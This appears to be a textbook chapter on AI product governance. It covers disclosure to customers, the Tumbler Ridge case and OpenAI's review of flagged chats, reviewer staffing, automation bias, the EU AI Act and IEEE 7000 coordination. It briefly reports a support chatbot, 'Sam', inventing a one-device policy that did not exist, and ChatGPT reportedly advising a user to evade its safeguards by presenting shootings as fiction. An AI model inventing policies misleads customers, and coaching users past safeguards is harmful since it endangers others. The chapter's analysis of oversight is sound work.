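Engineers can reduce such mistakes by having the assistant quote approved text on prices and rights, and pass a question on when it finds no such text. Managers still have to decide what happens when the assistant gets something wrong. The simplest policy is to honour its statement if the customer reasonably relied on it, up to a fixed amount. Suppose the assistant handles 50,000 chats a month and gives a wrong price or entitlement in 0.2% of them, or 100 chats. If customers rely on the answer in a quarter of those chats and each case costs €60, the policy costs €1,500 a month. The company can also use this estimate to decide how much to spend on better answers.

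The company behind Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, concealed its use of AI in customer support, and in April 2025 the AI gave a user a wrong answer. Some users had found that the program logged them out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and the AI, under the name "Sam", replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed. The user posted the reply online, and other customers announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and explained that a change meant to improve security might have caused the logouts. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

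A label might have led customers to doubt the invented policy sooner, though it would not have corrected it. The human name probably made the policy look like an official decision. It might also have helped to tell the support team about the security change and add it to the information the assistant could use, so that the assistant had a real explanation to offer. Managers should therefore make sure that both the staff and the assistant have information about a product change before customers start asking about it.

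### Explaining data use

The software can show customers a short explanation when they start typing, offer equally large buttons for yes and no, and delete the chats of anyone who later withdraws consent. It can also let a customer get an answer to her question without allowing the company to train a model on the chat.

Management has to decide which uses of customer data it is willing to describe in plain words, which also helps it judge whether those uses are acceptable. If a manager does not want customers to know that an outside firm reads their complaints, the company should consider stopping the practice rather than describing it more vaguely. The company also cannot promise that nobody else will train on its customers' chats unless its contracts with suppliers forbid it.

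Fewer customers may agree to share their chats when the consent screen is clearer. If 10,000 customers a month see the screen and the share who accept falls from 80% to 50% after the company rewrites it, the company loses 3,000 customers' chats a month. Managers may see this loss as a result of being honest, but it also suggests that some customers who accepted the old wording had not understood it. Before returning to that wording, the company can look for other training material, such as invented conversations or chats from paid volunteers.

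### Announcing changes and faults

An AI assistant's behaviour can change while the product looks the same. For example, it may refuse requests that it accepted the day before because a supplier updated the model or an engineer altered its instructions. Engineers can record which version produced each answer and compare versions on a fixed set of questions, but they cannot decide which differences customers deserve to hear about. Announcing every small update would teach people to ignore the announcements, so it makes sense to announce mainly the changes that affect what the assistant may decide, what it does with data or how reliable it is.

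Faults are more embarrassing to announce, but Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of one in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025. Three bugs had made its Claude models give worse answers during August and early September. One of them, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

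The company also explained why it had been slow to find the causes. Its own tests had missed the decline users reported, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which it occurred. Some users had suspected the company of lowering quality because of high demand, but it said it never did this.

The report came 43 days after the first bug appeared, although Anthropic had acknowledged problems on its status page earlier in September. Much of the delay was unavoidable, because a company cannot announce a fault it has not noticed. But a company can warn customers that some answers may be unreliable before its engineers have found the cause. Customers can then check their work or wait, and the full technical explanation can follow.

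Telling customers about a fault can lead to more calls to the help line and give customers evidence for a claim, and competitors may quote the notice. It can also save engineers time, since customers who know about the fault can report useful examples. A company that buys its model from a supplier will depend on the supplier for much of this information, so its contract should require prompt notice of faults and planned changes.

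### A disclosure policy

The table turns these decisions into requirements for the online shop. The figures are illustrative, and the shop should check them against the law wherever it operates.

| Subject | Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Customers know before the first exchange that they are dealing with an AI. | 48 of 50 test customers answer correctly when asked whom they dealt with. |
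| Direct questions | The assistant identifies itself as an AI whenever a customer asks. | 20 wordings, each tried 10 times in every language with the finished persona. No denials and at most two evasive answers in 200. |
| Purpose | The shop tells customers when it has instructed the assistant to favour certain products. | Every such instruction has a matching sentence on the screen. |
| Mistakes | The shop honours a wrong price or entitlement if the customer reasonably relied on it. | Staff settle claims up to €500 at once. A manager decides larger ones within two working days. |
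| Data use | Customers understand what the shop does with their chats before they agree. | 40 of 50 lay readers pass the comprehension test. Refusing takes no more taps than agreeing. |
| Changes | The shop announces changes to what the assistant may decide or how it uses data. | 14 days in advance. The shop asks for new consent where the law requires it. |
| Faults | The shop publishes a notice and contacts the customers concerned. | Notice within 24 hours of confirming a fault that affects 1% of a day's chats, or any wrong answer about safety. An explanation within 30 days. |

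For the comprehension test, the team recruits 50 people who do not work for the company or in software. They see the consent screen on a phone, as customers would, and then put it away and answer three questions in their own words:

1. Who can read your chats?
2. What else does the shop use them for?
3. What happens if you say no?

Someone who did not write the text marks the answers, and a reader must get all three right to pass. Yes-or-no questions would be easier to mark, but a reader who guessed every answer would pass one time in eight. Asking people whether they noticed the information is also not enough, because many participants in the British experiment remembered a label they had never seen.

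The number of readers matters as much as the threshold. Suppose only 70% of customers would understand a text. With 10 readers and a threshold of 8, it would still pass about 38% of the time. With 50 readers and a threshold of 40, it would pass only about 8% of the time, while a text that 90% of customers understand would pass about 99% of the time.

A text could reach 40 out of 50 even if all ten of the oldest readers failed. The team should look separately at the results for older people and for those reading in a second language, and recruit more of them if there are too few to judge. If several rewrites fail, the shop may be using the chats in so many ways that no short text can explain them. In that case, managers will have to give up some of those uses.

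## Providing people to judge what the system flags

In some AI-enabled products, software detects a possible danger and people decide what to do about it. A bank's software may stop a payment that looks like fraud, or a chatbot's monitoring system may flag a user who writes about killing someone. Engineers can build and improve the detector, but the company must still employ people to read what it flags, and must decide when those people should call the police or a relative. This is a form of human oversight, which means that people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it.

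OpenAI's ChatGPT is a well-documented example, because OpenAI explained its review process in some detail after a mass shooting in Canada.

### How OpenAI reviews flagged conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes four stages:

1. Automated systems look for warning signs in what users write and do. They include classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and software that recognises known harmful files.
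2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, decide that the user broke the rules or pass it on for closer review.
3. A small share of cases, with signs of serious real-world harm, go to a deeper investigation. Staff assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
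4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Most enforcement stays between OpenAI and the user. The company may ban the account, for example, and the user can appeal.

ChatGPT gives users who may harm themselves details of local crisis services, encourages them to talk to a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent when its system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, but it does not let the parent read the conversation. In April OpenAI promised that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for such alerts. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police in 2025, out of respect for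 users' privacy. The 2026 statement mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.

OpenAI does not state there how many reviewers it employs, how long they have for each case or how often it calls the police. In an August 2025 post, it described the reviewers of threats to others as "a small team" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). Readers therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI has enough people to carry out the sequence of steps it describes.

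### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account.

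On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote that reviewers had considered referring the account to the police, but the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required (O'Leary, 2026). The plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed dispute part of this explanation. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting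 lawsuits*).

OpenAI also has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed a second account that Van Rootselaar had used. The company discovered that account only after her name became public. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones reported in autumn 2026 that ChatGPT had advised her on how to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional.

The table separates the software's part from the company's.

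| Task | What happened | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the first account | The automated system flagged it about eight months before the shooting | Technical |
| Decide whether to tell the police | Staff reviewed the account, and the company made no report | Organisational |
| Keep a banned user out | The detection system missed the second account | Technical |
| Refuse dangerous requests | ChatGPT reportedly gave harmful advice | Technical |

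Marc Miller, Canada's culture minister, said in April that the case was "fundamentally a human error", because the software had flagged the account but people had not escalated it to the police (quoted in Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* (2026)). This fits the failure to report but not the second account or the chatbot's reported advice. Even the failure to report may have been due more to the rule than to the people who applied it. OpenAI has since made its criteria for referral more flexible, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. It would reach a different decision on the same evidence from the detector because it had changed an organisational measure.

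Such a case is easier to recognise after a shooting. O'Leary did not disclose how many other accounts the new criteria would catch, and most of their owners may never hurt anyone. No one can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February.

OpenAI's published versions of the old threshold also differ. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes the company as requiring a "credible or imminent plan", while O'Leary's letter has "credible and imminent planning". A believable plan for next year would meet the first version but not the second. The difference may be loose wording in a press statement, but reviewers need to know which version applies.

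### What Canada and the courts have done

Solomon and three other ministers questioned OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. The company then promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. O'Leary had said only that OpenAI loosened its referral criteria in the previous several months. Global News asked when, and got no answer. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to old bans. In March Solomon announced that OpenAI would do this, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

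Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. By then the Canadian AI Safety Institute was negotiating access to the company's safety protocols. Solomon complained that the government still did not understand the "black box" of OpenAI's enforcement threshold.

The government has since introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour and take emergency measures in crisis situations, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. They would also have to give a new regulator their criteria and processes for escalating dangerous conversations to the police, "if any exist", in the words of Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece whose author fears that companies will report too much.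 On this reading, a company would have to disclose its threshold, but a company without one would only have to say so. In November, experts were still urging members of parliament to pass the bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits in California over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, brought by victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. It first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it asked the judge to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the American constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California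 case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reports.

The court has not settled that question. On 3 December the judge ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December, without the conversations about making weapons. The logs may show more clearly what the reviewers could see and what ChatGPT replied.

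Other critics worry more about excessive reporting. After the shooting, Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that AI companies should be open about how they handle such cases rather than refer more of them to the police. Many users had already objected in August 2025 to OpenAI reading conversations and reporting any of them. A company that lowers its reporting threshold will probably identify more dangerous people, but it will also report more harmless users, such as people writing crime novels.

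### How many reviewers a detector needs

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The working times below are also illustrative.

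Each week, the detector flags 1,080,000 people who are at risk. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 798.8 million who are not, or 7,988,000 people. Only 12% of the roughly 9.1 million people flagged are therefore at risk. False alarms outnumber true ones because the group not at risk is so much larger.

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each person, reviewing 9,068,000 flags takes about 756,000 hours. A reviewer who spends 30 hours a week on cases can handle 360, so the company would need about 25,000 reviewers, plus managers, trainers and people to cover holidays.

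Engineers can reduce this number by having a second model read the flagged conversations. If it removes nine in ten false alarms without losing any true ones, the company needs only about 5,200 reviewers.

| | 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 90% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 70% caught, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom the system flags | 1,080,000 | 1,080,000 | 840,000 |
| Other people whom the system flags | 7,988,000 | 798,800 | 798,800 |
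| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% | 51% |
| People at risk whom the system misses | 120,000 | 120,000 | 360,000 |
| Reviewers | 25,200 | 5,200 | 4,600 |

The last column shows what can happen if engineers reduce false alarms only by making the detector stricter. The company still needs over 20,000 fewer reviewers than in the first column, but the system misses 240,000 more people at risk each week. Although an engineer can make this change by editing one number, whoever is responsible for the product's safety should decide whether to make it, because it determines who gets help.

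A company does not have to send every flag to a person. ChatGPT can point a sad user to a helpline without anybody reading the conversation, and doing so by mistake does little harm. The case for human review is much stronger when the next step is calling the police. If every flag from the first detector went straight to the police, they would receive almost eight million mistaken reports a week.

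Planned violence against others is presumably much rarer than suicidal intent. Suppose it concerns one user in 100,000, or 8,000 people a week, and the better detector again catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. It then flags 7,200 dangerous users and about 800,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. Checking these flags takes about 2,240 reviewers. If they recognise 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly report 1% of the harmless ones, the police receive about 6,500 justified reports and 8,000 mistaken ones, so more than half of the reports are wrong.

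### When review by people fails

The calculation assumes that reviewers make up their own minds. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, gives reason to doubt this. People may follow a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received the unaltered advice. The result suggests that training is not enough to make people catch a machine's errors. However, the trial was small, and it had no group without advice, so it does not show that the doctors would have done better alone.

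Reviewers may also reproduce a system's biases. Wilson and colleagues, also in 2025, asked 528 people to choose job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, in up to 90% of cases. Reviewers may likewise not correct a detector that flags a threat more often in one community's slang than in standard English.

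The amount of work each answer requires also matters. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues in the same year, 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct each error they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to point it out. A company could easily create the same problem by letting reviewers dismiss a case with one click but requiring a two-page report to escalate it.

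People do sometimes step in without a prompt. Some workers in the Alibaba experiment did, but they were trying to help a customer in a live chat.

At Tumbler Ridge, the software raised an alarm and the company decided not to report it, so automation bias does not explain the case very well. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms may become too slow to believe a true one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a related effect in 2005 when volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading conversations differs from searching pictures, so these percentages will not apply directly. Still, a company that looks for rare threats should expect its reviewers to miss more of them than they did in training, where the threats were probably more common.

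When a review goes wrong, it is easy to blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Miller's remark about human error comes close to shifting blame in this way. If the plaintiffs are right, two of the people nearest to the case recommended calling the authorities and somebody else decided not to.

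Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made a broader criticism in 2022 after examining 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can therefore do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe and letting agencies and suppliers shift responsibility onto the person overseeing it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review both.

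Green's criticism applies to companies too, but leaving out the reviewers would not solve the problem here, because either the detector would have to call the police automatically or nobody would. His demand for evidence is more useful. Before a company relies on its reviewers, it can mix invented threats into their ordinary work and count how many they find.

### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight mainly in Articles 14 and 26, both of which concern high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to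 people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Under the timetable described earlier, these duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and a private company's monitoring of chatbot users does not seem to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The two articles are still a reasonable checklist for such a company, but the research shows that it could meet every item by doing little. The doctors in Pakistan were competent, trained and free to reject the advice. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer, although a reviewer with 20 seconds for each conversation cannot exercise much oversight.

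"Support" is the vaguest of the four words in Article 26 and probably the most valuable. A company could read it as requiring only a helpful manual, or as requiring enough colleagues, an expert to call at night and a manager who backs an unpopular decision.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people have to confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. This protects people from a false match. A company that wants to avoid missing a dangerous user needs a different rule. Suppose each reviewer misses one real threat in ten, independently of the other:

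- If both have to agree before the company calls the police, they miss 19% of the threats, because either one can stop the report.
- If both have to agree before the company dismisses the case, they miss only 1%, because both have to make the same mistake.

Two reviewers with the same training will often make the same mistake, so the real difference is smaller. The second rule also produces more mistaken reports. A company could use that rule to decide which cases to investigate further, and require two people to agree before it makes a report.

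### What the company has to supply

#### Time for each case

A reviewer may be able to recognise a joke in five minutes, but reading three months of conversations takes longer. The company should measure how long careful reviewers take and plan for a second stage, because a plan based only on the average case will leave out the people needed for longer investigations. In the example with 1.88 million flags a week, suppose 1% of cases go to a deeper investigation of two hours each. This adds about 37,600 hours a week, or 1,250 people, to the 5,200 first-stage reviewers.

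The company also needs a limit on how long a flag may wait before somebody reads it. It can use the queue calculation for the help line to work out how many reviewers it needs each hour to meet that limit. If the chatbot runs outside office hours, the review service must too, because a threat to kill someone that night may arrive on a Sunday evening.

#### Power to act

A reviewer who thinks someone is in danger should be able to suspend the account and send the case directly to the person who decides whether to involve the police. That person needs a deadline for deciding and a deputy. If she rejects a reviewer's recommendation, she should write down her reason and sign it. The Value Register is a good place for this rule and the names of those responsible, but the cases belong in a more protected file.

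A rule requiring signed reasons for decisions would make it much easier to find out whether a reviewer missed the danger or a manager overruled her, though it would not make every decision right. The public still cannot tell this in the Tumbler Ridge case. The rule should also make escalating a case no more work than dismissing it, so that nobody drops a case to avoid filling in a form.

#### A written threshold

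The people who apply the threshold need it in words that two of them would read in the same way. An illustrative version might require a report to the police within two hours if a user both:

- expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure another person
- identifies a target, seeks a weapon, has begun to prepare or has returned after a ban for violence

The user does not have to mention a date. Reviewers may set aside fiction and historical questions only after reading the rest of the user's conversations, because someone can present a real plan as fiction.

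The company can test a draft threshold on old cases before adopting it. If the draft would have produced 5,000 reports last month, managers should ask the police whether they could have handled that many. Managers should also check whether the extra reports concern dangerous people or mainly people with a dark imagination. Whenever the threshold changes, someone has to decide whether to apply the new one to accounts already banned.

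Banning a user stops her from getting further help from that account, but it also stops the company from seeing what she is planning there, and she may open another account. Whenever the company bans someone for violence, a reviewer should therefore record whether it told anyone outside the company, and why or why not.

#### Care for reviewers

Reading threats and suicide plans all day can make people ill. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay US$52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said their work had damaged their mental health.

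A more accurate detector can make each reviewer's work more distressing. In the example, a reviewer sees 360 cases a week with either detector, but the number that concern people really at risk rises from about 43 with the first to about 207 with the better one. The company needs 20,000 fewer reviewers, but each remaining reviewer has almost five times as many distressing conversations.

The company should therefore spend some of the saving on better working conditions for reviewers. If reviewers spend 20 hours a week on cases instead of 30, the company needs about 7,800 of them instead of 5,200, still less than a third of the original number. They can use the other hours for training, discussing difficult cases with an expert, and work unrelated to violence. The company should offer counselling during paid hours, and reviewers should be able to ask for it without their managers finding out.

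## Making management and engineering decide together

Many of the measures above involve more than one department. Engineers set the point at which an AI assistant passes a customer to a person, but the head of customer service has to find the staff to take over. The company therefore has to settle who decides what, and record joint decisions so somebody can check them later.

### Who does what

Spiekermann and Winkler say a company cannot hand ethical engineering over to its compliance, risk management or social responsibility department. They want administrative leaders to work "hand-in-hand with the technical units". The table shows one way the online shop could divide the work. It includes support and legal staff because they are usually the first to hear from dissatisfied customers.

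| Who | Decides | Tells the others |
|---|---|---|
| Top management | How the values rank and how much money each requirement gets | What the company will give up to meet a requirement, such as revenue or an early launch |
| Engineers | How to build the feature | What the system will do, what it will not do and how often it fails |
| Customer service | The staff rota, within the budget | How many customers need a person, why they need one and how long each call takes |
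| Legal staff | Whether a plan meets the legal minimum | Which complaints and claims have arrived, and which laws are about to change |
| Value Lead | How the team carries out the analysis | Where the plans of the other groups conflict |

Engineers can easily forget to explain what a system will not do. If they report that an AI assistant "handles billing questions", a manager may assume it can correct a bill. It would be more useful to write that the assistant can explain a bill but not change one, so every customer with a wrong bill will need help from a person.

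The Value Lead helps managers and engineers understand each other. If a manager asks for "good service", she turns this into a threshold. If an engineer wants to lower a confidence setting, she asks how many more customers will get a wrong answer. Spiekermann and Winkler expect her to have substantial ethical knowledge, know the technical details of common values such as privacy, and understand system development well. Few people have all these skills, so a company may have to train someone.

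IEEE 7000 specifies that Value Leads are not "the person in charge of ethics". If they were, everyone else could treat ethics as somebody else's job. An executive who wants to let customers wait longer, for example, has to make and sign that decision herself. But a Value Lead who only mediates cannot stop a bad decision, so the company has to name someone else who can.

A small firm may give the role to someone who already has another job. It should avoid choosing a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, because she would have a stake in the disputes she mediates.

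### The five organisational conditions

The introduction to IEEE 7000 lists five conditions in the company that support the method. Spiekermann and Winkler write that companies "must" meet them. The text published by ISO/IEC/IEEE is weaker. It describes them as examples of policies that make the standard easier to apply, and the introduction is not formally part of the standard. A company could therefore follow the standard without meeting all five, and anyone judging its product should ask about them separately. For the online shop, they might mean the following:

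1. **Readiness to include a wide group of stakeholders.** The shop pays customers and help line staff to take part before the engineers have settled the design. It also invites people who have given up on the assistant, since they know most about its faults.
2. **An open, transparent and inclusive project culture.** Everyone on the project can read the Value Register, including the disagreements. A support agent can add a problem to it without asking her manager.
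3. **A commitment to quality.** The team postpones a release that fails its tests, even if the shop has already announced the date.
4. **A dedication to ethical values from the top.** Executives rank the values themselves, sign the ranking and attend the meetings at which values conflict with revenue.
5. **Enough time and resources for defining ethical requirements.** The project plan contains hours for this work, and the budget covers the measures that follow from it.

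The fifth condition is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the plan includes the hours. The fourth is the hardest, because any chief executive can claim to be committed to ethics. One way to test it is to ask when the company last gave up money or delayed a launch to uphold one of its values. If nobody can remember such a case, the company may have been lucky enough never to face that choice, but more likely it always puts revenue first.

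### One change, decided jointly

Suppose the shop's engineers want the assistant to hand over fewer calls. It currently passes a customer to a person whenever it is unsure of the answer. The engineers propose that it first ask the customer another question and try again. They expect this to reduce hand-overs in a busy hour from 60 to 45. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The engineers assume the remaining calls will still take six minutes each. By the formula used earlier for the help line, eight people on duty, instead of the present nine, could then meet the three-minute target. Each position on duty takes four full-time jobs to fill, so removing one looks like a large saving.

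The support staff make their own forecast. They listen to a sample of the calls that the assistant would keep and find that these are mostly easy and take four minutes on average. Without these calls, the help line would have 60 minutes less work an hour, instead of the 90 minutes less that the engineers assumed. They also expect five of the 15 customers to come back because the assistant's second attempt did not help. These customers will be annoyed and need ten minutes each, which adds 50 minutes of work.

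The help line would therefore receive 50 calls an hour averaging seven minutes each, which is 350 minutes of work compared with 360 today. Nine people would answer 96% of the calls in time, but eight would answer only 87%, so the shop could not cut the position.

The change may still be good for customers, because ten of the 15 would get an answer at once. The executive has to weigh this against the time the other five would lose. Nobody knows yet whether five is the right number, so she agrees to a trial with 10% of customers for four weeks. The engineers log every chat that the old setting would have handed over. If every hour is as busy as the one in the example, there will be about 590 of these chats, enough to estimate to within about four percentage points the share of customers who come back.

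| Part of the entry | Content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The assistant makes one more attempt when it is unsure. Customers who ask for a person still get one at once. | Head of engineering |
| Value and requirement affected | Helpfulness: 95% of customers who ask for a person reach one within three minutes. | Value Lead |
| Forecast | 50 calls of seven minutes in a busy hour. Nine people on duty, as before. | Head of customer service |
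| Legal check | Reports of fraud go straight to a person. | Legal staff |
| Budget | The shop keeps all nine positions during the trial and for three months after release. | Executive |
| Condition for release | At most 25% of the customers in the logged chats come back with the same problem within seven days. | All three signatories |
| Trigger for reversal | More than 30% come back in any week, the service level is below 95% for two weeks running, or the assistant fails any of 200 weekly test requests for a person. | All three signatories |
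| Signatures | Executive, head of engineering, head of customer service | |

The head of engineering signs for what the software does, the head of customer service for the forecast, and the executive for the money. If customers wait too long, the shop can find out which of the three was wrong. Having all three sign for the whole document would be less useful, because each could assume that the other two had checked it. If the three cannot agree, the executive decides within five working days and writes down her reason.

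The limit of 25% is a value judgement. The change would reduce the workload as long as fewer than six of the 15 customers (40%) came back, but the executive sets a stricter limit because a customer who has to come back has already lost time. The trial will settle the disagreement by measurement rather than argument, since it will fail if the support staff are right and pass easily if the engineers are.

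Whether to cut a position is a separate decision. Eight people would be enough only if almost no customers came back, because even one coming back each hour would put the service level just below 95%.

Reversing the change should be much easier than releasing it. The engineers keep the old setting available, and the head of customer service can restore it the same day without calling a meeting. She may sometimes reverse a harmless change because waits grew for another reason, such as a flu outbreak among her staff. This does little harm, because the engineers can switch the new setting back on.

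### The same change, made by engineers alone

If the engineers did not have to ask anyone, they could make the change in an afternoon. Their main measure of success might be the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a hand-over, whether or not the assistant solved the problem. The change would raise this rate from 85% to about 88%, partly because it would count the first chats of customers who gave up on the assistant and came back later.

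A finance manager might then notice the fall in hand-overs and cut one position, and about one customer in eight would wait too long. Nobody would have broken a rule or meant any harm. The support staff would probably notice the problem first, but they would not know about the new setting, and the engineers would see only a better containment rate.

Engineers already make some ethical choices in places where few managers would look. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (Treude, Baltes and Cheong, 2026) examines 25 software projects that have instruction files for AI coding agents, and presents six examples. One file tells the agent to test for bias by checking whether people with the same qualifications but different names get different results. Another tells it to follow "all guidelines for ethical AI", which gives the agent little specific guidance. The researchers picked the examples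 to illustrate the practice, so they do not show how common it is.

The shop could use such a file to forbid agents to change the hand-over setting without the number of a signed entry in the Value Register. But Treude and colleagues point out that nobody has yet established whether agents reliably follow ethical instructions of this kind. It would be safer for the engineers to build a check that blocks the release when the number is missing.

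### Why coordination failed in the past

Three interview studies from 2019 to 2023 describe what happened when technology companies hired people to work on ethics. All three relied on people who agreed to talk, so they are better evidence of how coordination fails than of how often it fails.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, most of whom were responsible for ethics in large companies with offices in California. The researchers call them "ethics owners", because "owning" something in these companies means overseeing it across departments, usually without sole responsibility. The interviewees struggled to work out where they belonged in the company, because their work overlapped with that of the legal, policy, safety, research and design teams. It was also often unclear whether they should report to an executive responsible for internal matters, such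 as the chief technical officer, or external ones, such as the chief legal counsel.

One ethics owner said that their company rewarded people for revenue, launches and clicks. Ethics owners regularly discussed how to include a measure of ethics in annual staff reviews. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the industry's older commitments, including its faith in markets and in technical solutions, might absorb the new commitment to ethics.

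Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. One recalled people asking "Whose job is this?" when new topics came up. A few organisations had begun to spread accountability across several teams and to give staff a way to take problems to management.

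By 2023 more companies had official ethics staff, but those staff still lacked authority. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on responsible AI. Product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but they often asked for advice just before a launch, too late to act on it. Ethics staff could rarely insist on a change, so they had to persuade product managers, who controlled the time and money. Some ethics staff avoided the word "ethics" and talked about product quality instead.

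Ali and colleagues also report that companies wanted numbers, but the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Speaking up was risky too. One interviewee left his company because he expected that he would have to blow the whistle without protection.

Each of these problems suggests a way to improve the shop's procedure. The Value Register should assign duties to posts as well as to named people, so that the duties survive a reorganisation. Engineers should open an entry when they propose a change, not after they have finished it. A written trigger for reversal also protects the person who uses it, because she is applying a rule her superiors signed and does not have to accuse anyone.

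### Whether matters have changed

Companies have made progress since then, mainly in awareness and formal structure. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The more recent studies describe specialised jobs, written company policies, regular fairness tests and oversight boards with members from several departments. In some companies, managers now consider good documentation when they judge an employee's performance, which ethics owners in 2019 hoped for but did not have.

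Time, staff and priority for responsible AI seem to have improved much less. Deng and colleagues found reports in more than 120 of the 161 studies that companies put responsible AI behind other development work. The people who do this work are often too few and must keep to the timetables and budgets that product teams set. Two of the studies that mention unreasonable deadlines date from 2024 and 2025.

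The figure of 120 counts studies, not companies, and covers more than six years, so it includes many of the old complaints. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and people who feel overworked have good reason to mention it when interviewed. Few of the studies look at generative AI or at the companies that develop the most capable models. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they see the industry up close, but their employer has a stake in the subject.

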